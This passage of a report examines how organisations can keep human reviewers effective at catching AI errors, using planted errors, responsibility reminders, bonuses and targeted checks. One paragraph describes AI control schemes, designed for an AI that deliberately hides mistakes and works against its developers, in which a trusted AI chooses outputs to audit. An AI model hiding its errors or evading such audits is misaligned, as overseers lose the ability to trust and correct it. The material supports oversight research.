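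An organisation could plant errors among an AI's outputs in the same way. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and the organisation adds 100 outputs that it knows are wrong. Errors now make up 10% of what reviewers see instead of 1%. At the miss rates from the 2005 search experiment, reviewers would catch 8.4 of the ten real errors instead of seven, but they would have to check 10% more outputs and would probably raise more false alarms.

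The organisation could also use the planted errors to measure how well people check. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, it could estimate that they catch 70% of such errors, give or take about nine percentage points. An estimate based on ten real errors would be far less certain, even if someone later found all ten.

Planted errors could also make it affordable to pay for careful work. In the earlier example, a check takes a dollar's worth of the reviewer's time and catches 80% of errors. If 100 of 1,100 outputs contained planted errors, a bounty of $13.75 for each one caught would make checking worthwhile. A reviewer who checked every output would earn about $1,100 in bounties, which matches the value of their time. The organisation would not have to investigate each claim, because it would already know which errors it had planted.

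Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some of the fake threat images projected into X-ray scans look artificial, which could undermine the method. Similarly, a reviewer might learn to spot a sentence that doesn't match the AI's usual style without getting any better at finding the AI's real mistakes. Someone must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, or the organisation might publish them.

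The results also depend on which errors the organisation plants. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting mistakes such as a reversed sign or an unsuitable statistical test in analyses that experts have already verified. It cautions that such tests measure how well people detect those kinds of error, not kinds that nobody thought to plant. In the experiment with greenhouse-gas figures, people caught most misspelt numbers but missed most errors that required knowing the reporting rules. A company that planted only typing mistakes would therefore badly overestimate how well its reviewers detect other errors.

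The strongest evidence involving recent AI comes from the programmers who worked with a faulty coding agent. They fixed more of its silent defects after learning which of their solutions had been wrong, though practice may also have helped.

AI companies could use planted errors to test their oversight of AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors already do most of the checking of agents' work in research and development, and pass possible problems to people. The paper proposes planting flaws and measuring what share gets past both the monitors and the people, and how long the company takes to notice and fix a problem. It reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, such a test on the human reviewers.

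### Making someone responsible

If reviewers put in less effort because they expect someone else to catch errors, giving one person responsibility might help. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their answer.

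| What physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Only the reminders clearly helped. Full responsibility made no measurable difference. Shared responsibility may have done harm, as research on loafing predicts, but its difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

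The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the advice. Physicians who received reminders then changed their answers about as often as those with shared responsibility, but ended up far more accurate. The reminders may therefore have helped physicians decide which advice to accept. But each group had only 24 people, and the results don't show how physicians did specifically when GPT-5.2 was wrong. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders could lose their effect as people get used to them.

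Older studies of accountability had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not reliably change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

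Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues studied people who stop analysing an AI's recommendations after a series of correct ones (*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, 2023). In a criminal justice task with 239 participants, such a series made people perform worse. Explanations helped people override the AI's wrong decisions, though Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues argue that explanations can also encourage this loafing by making an AI seem more competent. The forms of transparency they tested, including having another person approve decisions, mostly left overall accuracy unchanged.

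One recommendation is to make each person's work visible to others, because people often try harder when they can be seen. Cymek's 2018 experiment supports this, since pairs who expected individual feedback did not loaf. The drawback is closer monitoring of staff. Visibility can also fail to help if it shows only activity. Students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked seemed to search thoroughly but still missed defects, so a supervisor would do better to track the errors people catch than the time they spend.

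### Paying for better checking

Bonuses for accuracy have had little effect in several of the experiments already described. In a test by Jain and colleagues, a bonus raised the accuracy of people judging sentences without AI help only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. Their accuracy did rise on the sentences the AI got wrong, to 67.1%, but they had not seen the AI's verdicts, so the bonus may have made them more careful without making them better at resisting wrong advice. When people had the AI's help, the bonus did not improve overall accuracy.

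A bonus may work better if it rewards people for thinking about cases where their own judgment is likely to help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared fixed bonuses with ones that depended on the AI's confidence and paid more in those cases. The variable bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental effort, and people completed fewer tasks. An employer would also need to know where human judgment helps, which is hard to measure and varies between people.

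### Choosing what people check

An organisation can also ask people to check fewer outputs. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending them only the cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 100 outputs as uncertain, including six of the errors. Reviewers who read only those 100 see errors in 6% of outputs instead of 1%, which should make the errors easier to notice. If they catch five, they find half of all the errors by reading a tenth of the outputs.

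The other four errors are among the 900 outputs that nobody reads. Checking a random 90 of these would turn up an error less than half the time, even if the reviewers missed nothing. Such checks may reveal a growing problem over several months, but they would do little to stop individual errors.

An AI's confidence is a poor guide to what people should check if the AI might be deliberately hiding its mistakes. AI control schemes try to keep AI systems safe even if those systems are working against their developers. In some of these schemes, a weaker but trusted AI chooses which outputs people audit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that these schemes assume an audit will reveal a successful attack. Researchers already create attacks to test such schemes, and could use the same attacks to measure whether human auditors recognise them.

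Better displays can also save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an AI agent's actions. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The saved time helps oversight only if people use it to check something else, and the extra confidence could make them less inclined to do so.

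People and AI can also handle different parts of a task, which was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis. But if an AI does all the calculations and a person judges only the test design, nobody checks the calculations. The company would still need planted errors or occasional independent checks to know whether the calculations are sound.

### Which remedy fits which problem

In the example of the safety report, the engineer who skims and the statistician who follows the AI's list need different remedies. A bonus might get the engineer to read more pages, but the statistician already reads them all. Hiding the AI's list would help the statistician, but it wouldn't stop the engineer from leaving the work to colleagues.

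| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Tests with recent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Independence | People may ignore good advice | GPT-4, with no clear gain over seeing the AI first |
| Tiebreak by a second person | Independence | A second judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, and fewer AI errors caught | Simulated from older data; the newest AI was ChatGPT 3.5 |
| Investigating disagreements | Independent objections | Long investigations | Only the calculation above |
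| Planted errors | Attention | Extra checking and realistic errors | No published test of reviewers at AI companies |
| Reminders of responsibility | Effort | People may get used to them | GPT-5.2, with 24 physicians receiving reminders |
| Pay for better checking | Effort | Money and fewer completed tasks | Mixed results |
| Checking only uncertain cases | Use of time | Confident errors get through | Projected for GPT-5.6 Sol, without new tests on people |

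None of these remedies would bring back the lawyer who dropped out, and some could drive more people away. Employers can tell staff to answer first or to check for planted errors, but volunteers can leave if the work becomes tedious. On Community Notes, most people who rated the first version of a collaborative note did not return to rate the second. A platform that tried any of these remedies would need to count how many volunteers stayed, as well as how many errors they caught.
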